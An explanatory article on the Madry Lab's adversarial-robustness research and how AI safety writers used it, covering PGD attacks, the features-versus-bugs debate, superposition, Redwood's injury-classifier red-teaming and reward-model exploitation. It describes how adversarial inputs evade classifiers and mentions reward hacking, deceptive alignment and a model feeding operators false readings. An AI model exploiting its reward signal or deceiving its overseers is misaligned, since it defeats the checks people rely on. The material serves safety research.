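# The Madry Lab's influence on AI alignment and safety thinking

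## What did the Madry Lab show about robustness and the features models learn?

The Madry Lab is the machine learning research group of Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is best known for its work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. Typically, a photograph is changed too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labeled the original correctly puts the altered copy in an unrelated class, often with high confidence. Writers on AI alignment often use the term more loosely, for any input that makes a model fail badly, but the lab's papers use the narrower sense. The lab first worked out how to train classifiers that resist such alterations. It then asked why this resistance seemed to reduce accuracy, and its answer developed into a theory of why adversarial examples exist.

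Madry has also held senior posts at OpenAI. In 2023 he set up its Preparedness team, which evaluates models for catastrophic risks before release, as The Information reported. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. The company said he would still do core safety work, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, but a person who had seen the internal announcement told The Information that the new role looked much less prominent. On 21 May 2026 he announced that he was leaving to start a venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*. That article dates his move to reasoning work to "last summer", a year too late, since Reuters (2024) reported it on 24 July 2024. In October 2026 La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work with Jakub Pachocki, its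 chief scientist. The lab's main papers on robustness came out between 2017 and 2019, before he held these posts.

### Training against the worst case

Before 2017, work on adversarial examples had fallen into a pattern: one group proposed a defence against the attacks then known, and another group broke it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by writing down exactly what a defended model ought to withstand. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the expected loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an input, y its correct label, and the loss a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. They put an adversary inside that objective:

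minimise over θ:  E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a perturbation added to the input, and S is the set of perturbations the adversary may use. Usually S contains every δ whose size, under some chosen norm, is at most a fixed limit ε; researchers call these ℓp-bounded perturbations. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which the 2017 paper uses, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change must be at most ε. Both norms only roughly capture whether two images look the same to a person, since rotating a picture by a few degrees can change many pixels by a lot and fool the classifier without fooling a person.

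The formula is appealing because it defines success. If the inner maximum is small for every image, then no allowed perturbation fools the model, even one from an attack nobody has thought of yet. But nobody knows how to compute that maximum exactly for a large network. The loss, as a function of the pixels, has many separate peaks, and an attack that finds one may miss a higher one.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an existing method that climbs in small moves. (It is "descent" only in the sense that it descends the negative of the loss.) One step is:

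xᵗ⁺¹ = Π ( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by α in that direction. It then applies the projection Π, which returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. In their experiments on photographs, the limit ε was 8 and the step α was 2, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack has already pushed it to 107 and the gradient there is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. After each step, the attack computes a new gradient at the changed image. The attack starts from a random point within the limit, and during training it took seven steps.

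Adversarial training repeats this inside the ordinary training loop. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each update needs seven extra gradient computations, so the method takes several times as much computation as normal training. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that adjusting parameters at the worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the method is justified by the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice.

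An experiment by Mądry and colleagues suggests that PGD finds perturbations close to the worst. They took individual images and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at local maxima of the loss that were far apart but had nearly the same value, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that works from gradients alone. They allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

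The strength of the attack used in training mattered a good deal. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation than PGD, takes a single large step. At larger values of ε, networks trained against it overfitted to the narrow range of examples it produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the task from unperturbed images. Mądry and colleagues explained geometrically that a boundary that has to keep clear of a box around each data point must bend more than one that only separates the points.

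They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST the limit was 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a change large enough to see.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, strongest PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
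| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The last column shows robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly after an attack alters each one within the limit. The ordinary MNIST network fell to 6.4% under the single-step attack alone. On MNIST, the method came close to solving the problem as posed, although accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations were somewhat larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, it was a large gain over no robustness, but the result was "still far from satisfactory", in the paper's words. These figures are from 2017. By 2024, the leading models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had passed 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, still well below their accuracy on unaltered images.

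### Why robustness can cost accuracy

The CIFAR-10 row also shows that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. One might have expected the opposite, because adding altered copies of training images is a common way to improve a classifier, and adversarial training looks like the most demanding version of that technique. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that the drop may come from the task itself rather than from an immature method, and they built a toy task in which it provably does.

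The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature of the input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. A weak feature is little use alone, because its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Training only for accuracy will therefore favour the weak features over the strong one.

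Suppose an adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.06. This is tiny compared with the standard deviation of any single weak feature, which is 1. But the adversary can shift all 10,000 against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The mean is then on the wrong side of zero by three of the average's standard deviations, and accuracy falls from about 99.9% to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

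Tsipras and colleagues prove that no way of combining the strong and weak features gives both high accuracy and high robustness in this task. A classifier with error rate e on clean inputs has robust accuracy of at most 19e. For example, a classifier that is 99% accurate errs on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5%, so in at least four out of five of those cases the classifier must follow the weak features rather than the strong one. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class, so the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right now look exactly like those cases. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. For a classifier that is 96% accurate, the limit is 76%. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to the best possible classifier, built with full knowledge of how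 the inputs arise.

It is less clear how far this result applies to photographs. By construction, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on the toy task, whereas people seem to recognise photographs accurately even after faint changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even where a perfect classifier exists, trained models may still rely on brittle features, and will lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them.

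Their experiments support the same conclusion but don't settle it. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training lowers accuracy only because there is too little data. The researchers also used standard training to fit linear classifiers on digits, using only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training, and adding the less correlated pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

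### Useful features that people cannot see

The digits experiment suggests that brittleness might come from the data rather than the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to image classifiers in general. They argued that a classifier errs on adversarial examples because it responds to patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated these examples as aberrations caused by high-dimensional inputs or by chance patterns in a finite training set.

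The claim needs a definition of "feature". For Ilyas and colleagues a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, the definitions run as follows:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. In words, it correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is robust (γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0) if E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. It still correlates with the label after an adversary has done its worst to every input.
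- A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

The 2018 toy task illustrates the difference between these definitions. After rescaling, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of about 0.95, slightly above the strong feature's 0.90, and ordinary training takes only these two values into account. Under shifts of up to 0.06, the strong feature keeps a correlation of 0.84, while the average's correlation drops to about −0.95.

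Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so the paper tests the idea indirectly, by building altered training sets. The first experiment tries to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. It uses the activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network as a stand-in for "the robust features", since the network's final decision is based on them. For each training image x, the procedure picks a random starting image, regardless of x's label, and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until the network's activations on it nearly match those on x. The new image gets x's label. Any feature that the robust network doesn't use should then be left over from the random starting image, and so carry no information about the label.

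Ilyas and colleagues next trained a fresh network on these "robustified" images, without adversarial examples, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The new network had good accuracy on clean images and substantial accuracy under attack, though it did not match the robust network that had supplied the activations. As a control, they built a second set the same way from an ordinarily trained network. Training on that set gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the procedure was not just encoding the old network's weights in the images.

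This shows that ordinary training can produce a robust classifier if the data are right, so vulnerability depends on the dataset as well as the training method. The approach doesn't save the computation of adversarial training, because someone has to train the robust network first. The result also doesn't prove that the missing information was useful for classifying real images, which is the part of the claim most people would find surprising.

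To address this, the second experiment takes a training image, say of a dog, and chooses another class as a target, say cat. It perturbs the image within a small limit until an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a cat, then adds it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the new set looks like clear photographs with wrong labels. A new network is trained on this set from scratch, then tested on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

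Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of this experiment. In one, they chose the target class at random for each image, so its visible content carried almost no information about its new label. In the other, they used a fixed rule to assign each original class a new one, so every dog was labelled "cat" and every cat got a third label. The second version is the harsher test because a network could do very well on that training set by learning to recognise dogs and labelling them cats, but it would then misclassify every dog in the real test set.

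| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, a network trained only on pictures that a person would call mislabelled classified 63.3% of real photographs correctly. One possible explanation is that the perturbations add a faint trace of visible "cat" to the dog pictures, and Gabriel Goh later found a small leak of this kind in the random version. This explanation is less plausible for the fixed-rule version, where the visible features point firmly to the wrong answer and a network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

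So the perturbations that fool a network contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class, and a new network can learn that class from them. The new network could not have generalised to the test set if the perturbations were meaningless noise peculiar to the first network. The experiment does not establish that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, citing adversarial examples Preetum Nakkiran had constructed that cannot teach a network to generalise. Other researchers soon disputed how widely the paper's broader interpretation applies.

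The account also offers an explanation for why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training data, which had puzzled the field. If both networks have learned the same non-robust features from the same kind of data, an example that exploits those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-rule dataset, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50, and compared its test accuracy with how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy after training on the mislabelled images were also easier to fool.

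The paper works out the mathematics for a simple case in which each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud of points and the classifier estimates the centre and spread of each cloud. The classifier in effect measures distance relative to the spread, so a short step counts as a long one in a direction where the data hardly vary. The adversary's limit, ε, is in plain Euclidean distance. This mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable, and for a given total variance the vulnerability is smallest when the clouds are equally wide in every direction. Adversarial training does not change the estimated centres, but it makes the estimated spread more even across directions, increasingly so as ε grows. The classifier becomes less sensitive along the directions in which small changes could fool it, even where those directions carry information about the class.

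On this view, adversarial training imposes a human preference about which features a model may use. The choice of ε and of the norm reflects which images people regard as the same, and nothing in the data favours that choice. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They also argue that relying on non-robust features limits interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Any explanation of such a model's decision that makes sense to people must leave out part of what the model used, because some of those features mean nothing to people. If this is right, the problem has to be fixed in training rather than by cleaning up the explanation afterwards.

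## What did safety researchers conclude from these results?

The best-known early agenda for AI safety research, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, came out in 2016, a year before the lab's paper on adversarial training, so it does not draw on that work. But the lab's results were later relevant to some of the problems it describes. These include keeping a system's behavior sensible when its inputs stop resembling its training data (robustness to distributional shift) and preventing it from earning a high score in a way its designers did not want (reward hacking). Amodei and colleagues noted that if a neural network computes the reward, adversarial examples might fool that network too. A system searching hard for reward would then be doing much the same thing as an attacker looking for inputs that fool the network.

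Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave adversarial robustness its own section, which cites three papers that Madry co-authored. It cites the 2017 paper as an example of research on ℓp-bounded perturbations, and a second paper, on fooling classifiers by rotating and shifting images, to show that attackers have other options. It cites the third, written with researchers outside the lab, to support the remark that defences are struggling to keep up with attacks. All three are passing citations, and the reference list does not include the 2019 features paper.

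The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues departs in part from the Madry Lab's 2017 formulation, which was by then the established way to study the problem. They grant that simplified problems help drive progress, but they warn researchers against concentrating too heavily on any one simplification. Malware, for example, can evade a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image or distort it in some new way. They place adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but they consider robustness to unforeseen kinds of attack fairly neglected and want the field to branch out.

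### The exchange in Distill

Dan Hendrycks had made much the same complaint in August 2019, when the online journal Distill published six comments on the features paper along with its authors' replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and had no failed attempts. Two initially sceptical commenters, Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, independently rebuilt the experiment on mislabelled images, so the disagreement was about what the results meant.

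Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the features account was right but was a special case of what people who study distributional shift had long held, that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations in the old data. As evidence, they described an experiment that put ImageNet photographs through an extreme high-pass filter, which removes everything but the finest detail. The filtered images look plain grey to a person, yet a network trained and tested on them got 50% right. They also pointed to tests where adversarial training lowered accuracy, including a drop from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with fog added. In their view, adversarial training had only biased the models towards different superficial statistics.

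Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that small bounded perturbations are a tiny part of what a model ought to withstand. They said their own work focused on "human-alignment", meaning whether models rely on the features people rely on. This is narrower than alignment in the safety literature, which usually concerns a system's goals.

Nakkiran's (2019) comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, was the most direct challenge. The lab had described two possible explanations for adversarial examples. In the first, they exploit quirks of a particular trained network, and better training would remove them. In the second, they exploit patterns that help classify new images. Nakkiran argued that both explanations are true, and built attacks that fit the first.

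An ordinary targeted PGD attack changes the image so as to lower the target network's loss on the wrong class. Nakkiran added a second term, so that the attack minimises

L(f, x, wrong class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The perturbation has to fool f while leaving the other ten correct. Any pattern that all the networks have learned is thus useless to the attack, and only the peculiarities of f remain. Nakkiran then tried these attacks on a fresh network, and also repeated the lab's experiment of training on perturbed images with the wrong labels, moving every label on by one class.

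| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Also fools a fresh network | Accuracy on true labels after training on the perturbed set | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column measures how well the network learned what a person would learn from the perturbed set, which is to recognise dogs and give them the next class's label. With Nakkiran's attacks, the network learns almost nothing else. With ordinary PGD it also learns the hidden patterns, since 23.7% and 33.2% are well above the 10% expected from guessing. But in the ℓ∞ case it relied more on the visible content than on the hidden patterns, so how strongly networks favour hidden patterns depends on how the images are made.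 The lab replied that networks trained on its own dataset had relied more on the hidden patterns.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A standard network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

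Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that removing the bugs will not remove the problem while useful non-robust features remain. They also noticed that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their own account of transfer predicts. Their reply is fair, though they defend a more modest claim than the one in the paper's title.

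In a comment titled *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that leaked visible features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version of the experiment, and found no sign of leakage in the fixed-rule version. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can also learn about real images from another model's ordinary mistakes. The lab explained this with the example of a horse that a mediocre classifier labels a frog because the background is green. A new network trained on this mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

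### What alignment readers took from it

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, highlighted the paper in issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research for a safety audience. He covered the full discussion and asked people to read the summaries and opinions together. He opened with two possible explanations, the first being that a model "hallucinates" a useless signal and becomes very sensitive to it. Elsewhere he summarised what appears to be the same paper as arguing that classifiers pick up real features that people can't detect and that "do generalize to the test set". Turner, at Oregon State University, announced a session on the features paper in an undated mailing-list message, *AI alignment reading group*, and linked to Shah's issue for the counterarguments. This shows that alignment researchers were reading the paper, but not that it changed anyone's research.

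Forum writers concluded that a model can score well by using real patterns that people neither see nor intend. For image classifiers, the evidence is good. It includes the fixed-rule experiment and the high-pass filter result, which involves no attack. The same seems to be true of medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a stricter definition than the lab's. It requires a non-robust feature to point to a different class after a small perturbation, while the lab required only that the feature stop being useful. Even under the stricter definition, its title describes such features as ubiquitous. On a set of organ images, the pixels that mattered to a robust network made more anatomical sense than those that mattered to an ordinary one.

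The lesson matters more for safety if hidden patterns can mislead a model when nobody is attacking it. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones. That alone is weak evidence, since any two models with different errors will each do better on some images. But the paper also presents causal evidence for a mechanism by which non-robust features interfere with the right answer. None of this work extends to goals. A classifier that uses an invisible texture to recognise cats is still doing what its training rewarded, and it would take a further argument to show that a system could pursue the wrong goals.

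Stephen Casper made the most explicit argument from the lab's result, in the ninth part of his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence on the Alignment Forum. He reviewed seven bodies of evidence on whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. He judged three inconclusive because either view can explain them, including transfer between networks and the accuracy lost through adversarial training. He counted the mislabelled-image experiments as strong evidence for features. He concluded from Nakkiran's construction that neither view is wholly right, but gave weight to the fact that such bugs appear only when someone adds a special term to find them. In his summary he called adversarial examples "definitively" features, although in the post itself he concluded that they are a mixture of the two, mostly features.

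Casper then concluded that if networks rely on useful patterns that mean nothing to people, explaining them through intuitive concepts may never fully succeed. He therefore favoured training networks to be robust and interpretable from the start over reverse-engineering them afterwards. The lab had argued something similar in 2019, but Casper used the argument to urge safety researchers to move effort away from reverse-engineering, a popular programme in their field.

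### Superposition as another cause

The main objection in the comments on Casper's post came from the theory of superposition. In this theory, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations and letting the directions overlap. (A "feature" here is a concept the network represents, while the lab uses the word for any function of the input.) If two directions overlap by 0.1, fully activating the first feature also makes the second look 10% active. Normally only a few features are active at once, so these errors stay small. But if an attacker finds 100 features that each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and raises each of them by 0.05, the target appears half active, even though each change was small.

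Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features. Casper argued that a network with more features to learn also gives an attacker more features to exploit, so superposition itself might not be the cause. He also doubted the measure of superposition, since rescaling a network's weights can change it without changing the network's answers. A commenter pointed out that the toy networks use the same weights for encoding and decoding, which rules out free rescaling, and Casper accepted the correction. They still disagreed about whether superposition could explain a finding that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones. Casper took the finding as evidence against superposition because thin layers have to hold more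 information per neuron. The commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition when the total number of neurons and the features stay the same.

Two later studies tested the idea by intervening. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features and cut the interference between features by about half. Some robust networks resisted attack better than the number of features they packed in would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

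To study a real network, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 models that the Madry Lab had adversarially trained and released. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations down into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last of the four stages they examined, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The experiment shows that making a real network robust changes this indirect measure of superposition, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to test the reverse by changing superposition in a real network and measuring its robustness.

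Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to answering Casper. In their artificial task each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They can therefore tell whether a perturbation has fooled the network or really changed the answer. They derived the most effective attack from the network's weights:

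δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that maps inputs into the compressed layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the true class and the wrong one. The attack changes each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between those two directions. The perturbations PGD found matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had room for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. The number of classes had not changed, so Casper's alternative explanation does not account for this result.

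The researchers also proposed an explanation for why attacks on one network can work on another. Networks trained on data with strong correlations between classes learned nearly the same arrangement of features, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When the data was uncorrelated, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from real photographs is more mixed. On CIFAR-10, overlap between class directions predicted the side effects of attacks well (a correlation of 0.89) when the final layer was limited to two dimensions, but those networks classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, brought the correlation back up to 0.79 without a deliberate limit on dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that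 superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary, and they present their explanation as a complement to the features account.

That seems the right reading of the recent work. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The features account describes which patterns in the data a network can learn, and superposition describes how the network stores them. The mislabelled-image experiment is still the hardest result for a pure superposition theory to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping pieces of useful circuits, which a new network can learn from, but they did not test this.

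Which explanation is correct matters to interpretability researchers because, if Casper is right, some of what a network uses has no meaning for people. If superposition is the main cause, the underlying features could be intelligible but packed too tightly to read, and work on separating them might also make networks more robust.

### Does adversarial training fix the cause?

Zack M. Davis drew on both of the lab's best-known papers in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The title comes from a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would always contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but that the network mislabels, and that no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably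 work given a large enough model and enough data. Davis considered this a central question for alignment. A function that judges whether an action looks good may be right on nearly every natural input and still be unsafe for guiding a huge search, because the search will find the inputs that the function misjudges.

Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's view. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained digit classifier with increasingly large perturbations, the successful ones began to look meaningful. For example, the attack would erase part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Davis found a later experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo more striking. They attacked adversarially trained networks with ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 30, whereas two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds tended to change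 their answers too, while random changes of the same size had no effect on them. Apparently, some of the robust networks' category boundaries had come to match people's.

One commenter thought adversarial training was "merely patching symptoms", teaching the model to play down certain features without correcting how it learns. The fog result Gilmer and Hendrycks cited supports this view, since a model with the right concept of a dog should not get worse at recognising dogs in fog. Another commenter replied that models rely less heavily on fine detail as they grow. One very large vision model classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first commenter suspected that its developers had targeted that benchmark, and the second agreed that adversarial examples still exist in such models.

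A third objection concerned Davis's remark that, on the features account, gradient descent is "too smart" and the fault lies with the test it was given. Go programs such as KataGo learn mainly by playing themselves rather than from human labels, yet people have beaten them with adversarial play. This is evidence that flawed labels don't explain every adversarial failure. It is weaker evidence against the features account, because self-play also has a training distribution, and an attacker can steer the game into positions that are rare in it.

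The first commenter's other point is harder to answer. Adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes and a correct label for every changed input. For photographs, researchers get both easily by assuming that a slightly altered dog is still a dog. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging how good a state of the world is, or for predicting which changes a powerful optimiser might make to it. The commenter considered asking people to label such cases directly, but that would be slow and expensive, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that human judgement also has adversarial examples.

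## Does adversarial robustness research reduce existential risk?

An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People who argue that robustness research reduces the existential risk from AI often merge three claims. The narrowest is that image classifiers should withstand ℓp-bounded perturbations, the problem the Madry Lab set out in 2017. The second is that language models must resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The strongest is that a powerful AI system must never fail catastrophically on any input, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Someone can accept one claim and reject the others. For example, a chatbot that resists every jailbreak could still pursue aims its developers did not intend.

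### Redwood's experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted a training method for settings where a single failure could be a catastrophe. Its paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), cites a 2014 paper on image classifiers and posts by two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, for the general idea of adversarial training. It cites two of the Madry Lab's best-known papers only in passing. It uses the 2017 paper to illustrate how large the field has become, and includes the features paper in a list of work on ℓp perturbations, the restriction Redwood wanted to drop.

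In their task, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, must block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. Here, an adversarial example is any passage that describes an injury but gets past the classifier, even if it doesn't resemble a passage the classifier gets right. Alignment writers use the term in this wider sense, and one commenter who was used to the narrower sense said this repeatedly confused them.

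The wider sense makes labelling harder. A slightly altered photograph keeps its label, but only a person could judge whether a new passage contained an injury, so Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors. The team first trained a classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages based on fan fiction, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

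| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an adversarial example, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took about twice as long, and the failure rate on ordinary passages did not change. That failure rate was low mainly because the classifier blocked any passage with an injury score above roughly 0.2%. This threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, though raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

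Redwood Research first presented the project as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment much less likely. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training while hiding other aims. Redwood later wrote that this presentation had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage with an unmistakable, gruesome injury, which the classifier scored at 0.10%. The team suggested several explanations: contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, the researchers had updated the model only once while collecting the last set of attacks, and the classifier may have learned to spot telltale signs of their attacks without becoming more robust elsewhere.

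Another of Redwood's explanations, that a small classifier can miss an injury simply because it doesn't understand the passage, matters more for alignment. Redwood worries about catastrophes that require competence, such as a model breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings. A model capable of that should also be capable of not doing it, so the team wanted future tasks in which only a capable model could fail. The experiment is decent evidence that this kind of robustness is hard to achieve, but it provides little evidence about whether a larger model and a better-run project would achieve it.

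### Models that exploit their own training

FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, gave a different reason to worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful system use other models to help train or check it. The usual example is a reward model, which learns to predict human approval and then provides the scores used to train the main system. As Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016, a system trained this way may find bad outputs that score well by mistake. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training favors whatever scores well and so acts as the attacker.

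FAR.AI rated the risk of such exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work they can't judge alone. It rated the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where a model copies human demonstrations, because there is no score to exploit. These ratings are subjective, but reward models for language have in fact given high scores to gibberish. To limit such exploitation, developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

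The post also infers that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable, citing the lab's proof, by Tsipras and colleagues, that accuracy and robustness can conflict, as well as image defences that lowered accuracy on clean images. A proof about a toy task can't by itself support a forecast about advanced AI. FAR.AI had more direct evidence against the hope that more capable systems will be more robust. Its researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

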